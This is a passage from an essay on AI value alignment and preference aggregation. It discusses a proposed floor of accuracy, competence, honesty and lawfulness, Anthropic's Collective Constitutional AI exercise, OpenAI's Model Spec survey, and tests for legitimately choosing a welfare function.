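Kazeev and Phan (June 2026) argue in *Position* that some questions should not be open to a vote at all, because even fairly collected preferences often include things that nobody should train into a model. For example, roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries most do. People also say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate answers.

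Kazeev and Phan instead propose a fixed floor, under which a model should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This differs from a welfare floor, which guarantees each group a minimum reward. Preferences can decide anything above the fixed floor, such as language, manners, and trade-offs like growth against conservation, where neither side's position requires inaccuracy, dishonesty or breaking the law.

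The four requirements, accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, were chosen because each can be judged by something other than approval. The facts determine whether a claim is accurate, and results show whether advice was competent. A model is honest if it doesn't assert what it represents as false. Lawfulness depends on whether rules apply predictably to everyone, and doesn't require obeying every statute.

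An obvious objection is that nobody elected the people who would set this floor, and that its contents come from one Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a fair process doesn't guarantee good norms. They also point out that ordinary RLHF already imposes the norms of whichever annotators the budget covered, and that these norms are harder for outsiders to see. They would publish the floor in numbered versions with reasons, and let affected communities challenge it.

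A more serious doubt is whether the floor can do what Kazeev and Phan want. Physical punishment at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness requirement doesn't exclude it there. The competence requirement might, since such punishment harms children's development, but only once someone has chosen development as the outcome to measure, and they treat the choice between contested outcomes as a legitimate trade-off. Their best reply is probably that the accuracy requirement at least obliges the model to tell parents about the harm.

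Requiring a model to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful doesn't determine the welfare function either, because a model could meet that floor under any of P, Q and R. The floor is useful because it would exclude a policy that pleased group A by deceiving it, but the people who vote would still have to decide how much C's losses count.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. In 2023, it ran a public-input exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a few developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public has little chance to contribute.

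Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, responded to the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, and could vote on existing rules or add their own.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. The organisers scored each proposed rule by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree with the rule. A rule with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36, while a rule with 65% support in both scores 0.42, although the average support is the same. This ranks rules exactly as Nash welfare would, with approval as the reward and every group counting equally. The organisers had therefore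 chosen a welfare function for the exercise.

Two of the public's proposals nearly addressed how to aggregate preferences. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither got into the constitution, because the opinion groups disagreed about them.

Anthropic then trained a research model on the public's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that this model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on the company's own constitution, and did equally well on other tasks. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

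OpenAI also funded experiments in democratic processes for governing AI in 2023, as its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes. In 2025 it asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked possible answers to contentious prompts, and OpenAI compared their views with the Spec.

| | Public constitution (2023) | Model Spec survey (2025) |
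|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 US adults | More than 1,000 people in several countries |
| What they could do | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank answers and explain their rankings |
| How the organisers used the responses | Multiplied agreement across opinion groups | Looked for disagreements with the Spec, which staff then reviewed |
| What changed | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Parts of the Spec |
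| Who had the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Neither company asked participants how to combine their answers, or how much a small group's objection should count. Both companies also remained free to reject the answers. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. By that standard, both companies consulted participants without giving them authority.

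Most people could look at a table of P, Q and R, without being told which rule selects which policy, and say which one they think is fair and why. A company might object that few people have a view on Nash welfare, which is true, but they don't need to know the term to make this judgment.

### Tests for a legitimate choice

If every procedure needs a rule that somebody chose earlier, no procedure can justify the first rule, so it matters a great deal how the choice is overseen and defended afterwards. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, draw a comparison with unelected officials. They argue that we generally accept controversial decisions by public health officials because elected bodies oversee the officials indirectly and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. A developer could meet similar conditions even though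 no perfect procedure exists for choosing a welfare function.

Disclosure comes first, since people can't challenge a rule they don't know about. The developer would publish the list of groups, their weights, the welfare function, and the scale and zero point of the rewards. Publishing the vectors for the rejected policies would let each group see what it gave up. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly argues that hospitals using AI should report publicly how benefits, burdens and errors fall on different people, and that technical checks alone cannot justify that distribution.

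The developer should also give reasons to the people who lose from its choice. If it picks P over Q, it owes group C an explanation of why gains of 0.2 each for A and B justify C's loss of 0.3. Saying that P has the highest sum only restates the rule. If it picks R, it owes an explanation to the 90% of users who would be better off under either alternative. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel writes that AI systems to which norms of justice apply must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the worst-off. That standard makes the explanation to C more urgent, but A and B deserve one too.

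People also need an appeals process that can change the decision. Members of group C might show that their reward model is faulty, that the developer left out part of their group, or that their weight ignores how much they depend on the model. Someone other than the developer should judge these complaints and be able to order a correction, because otherwise the developer would be judging complaints about its own decisions.

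Finally, the rule should be reviewed at fixed intervals. A small group should also be able to force a review, but changing the rule should take a wider vote. If both steps required two-thirds of users, group C could never force a review. Giving every group a veto over changes would make the first policy permanent.

A review of the welfare function should not rely only on the model's current users. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of "alignment-induced consensus". People who have taken advice for years from a model trained under one welfare function may come to find that function natural, so the training would be partly responsible for their approval. Reviewers would learn more by also asking people who stopped using the model, and people who never used it but are affected by what it writes.
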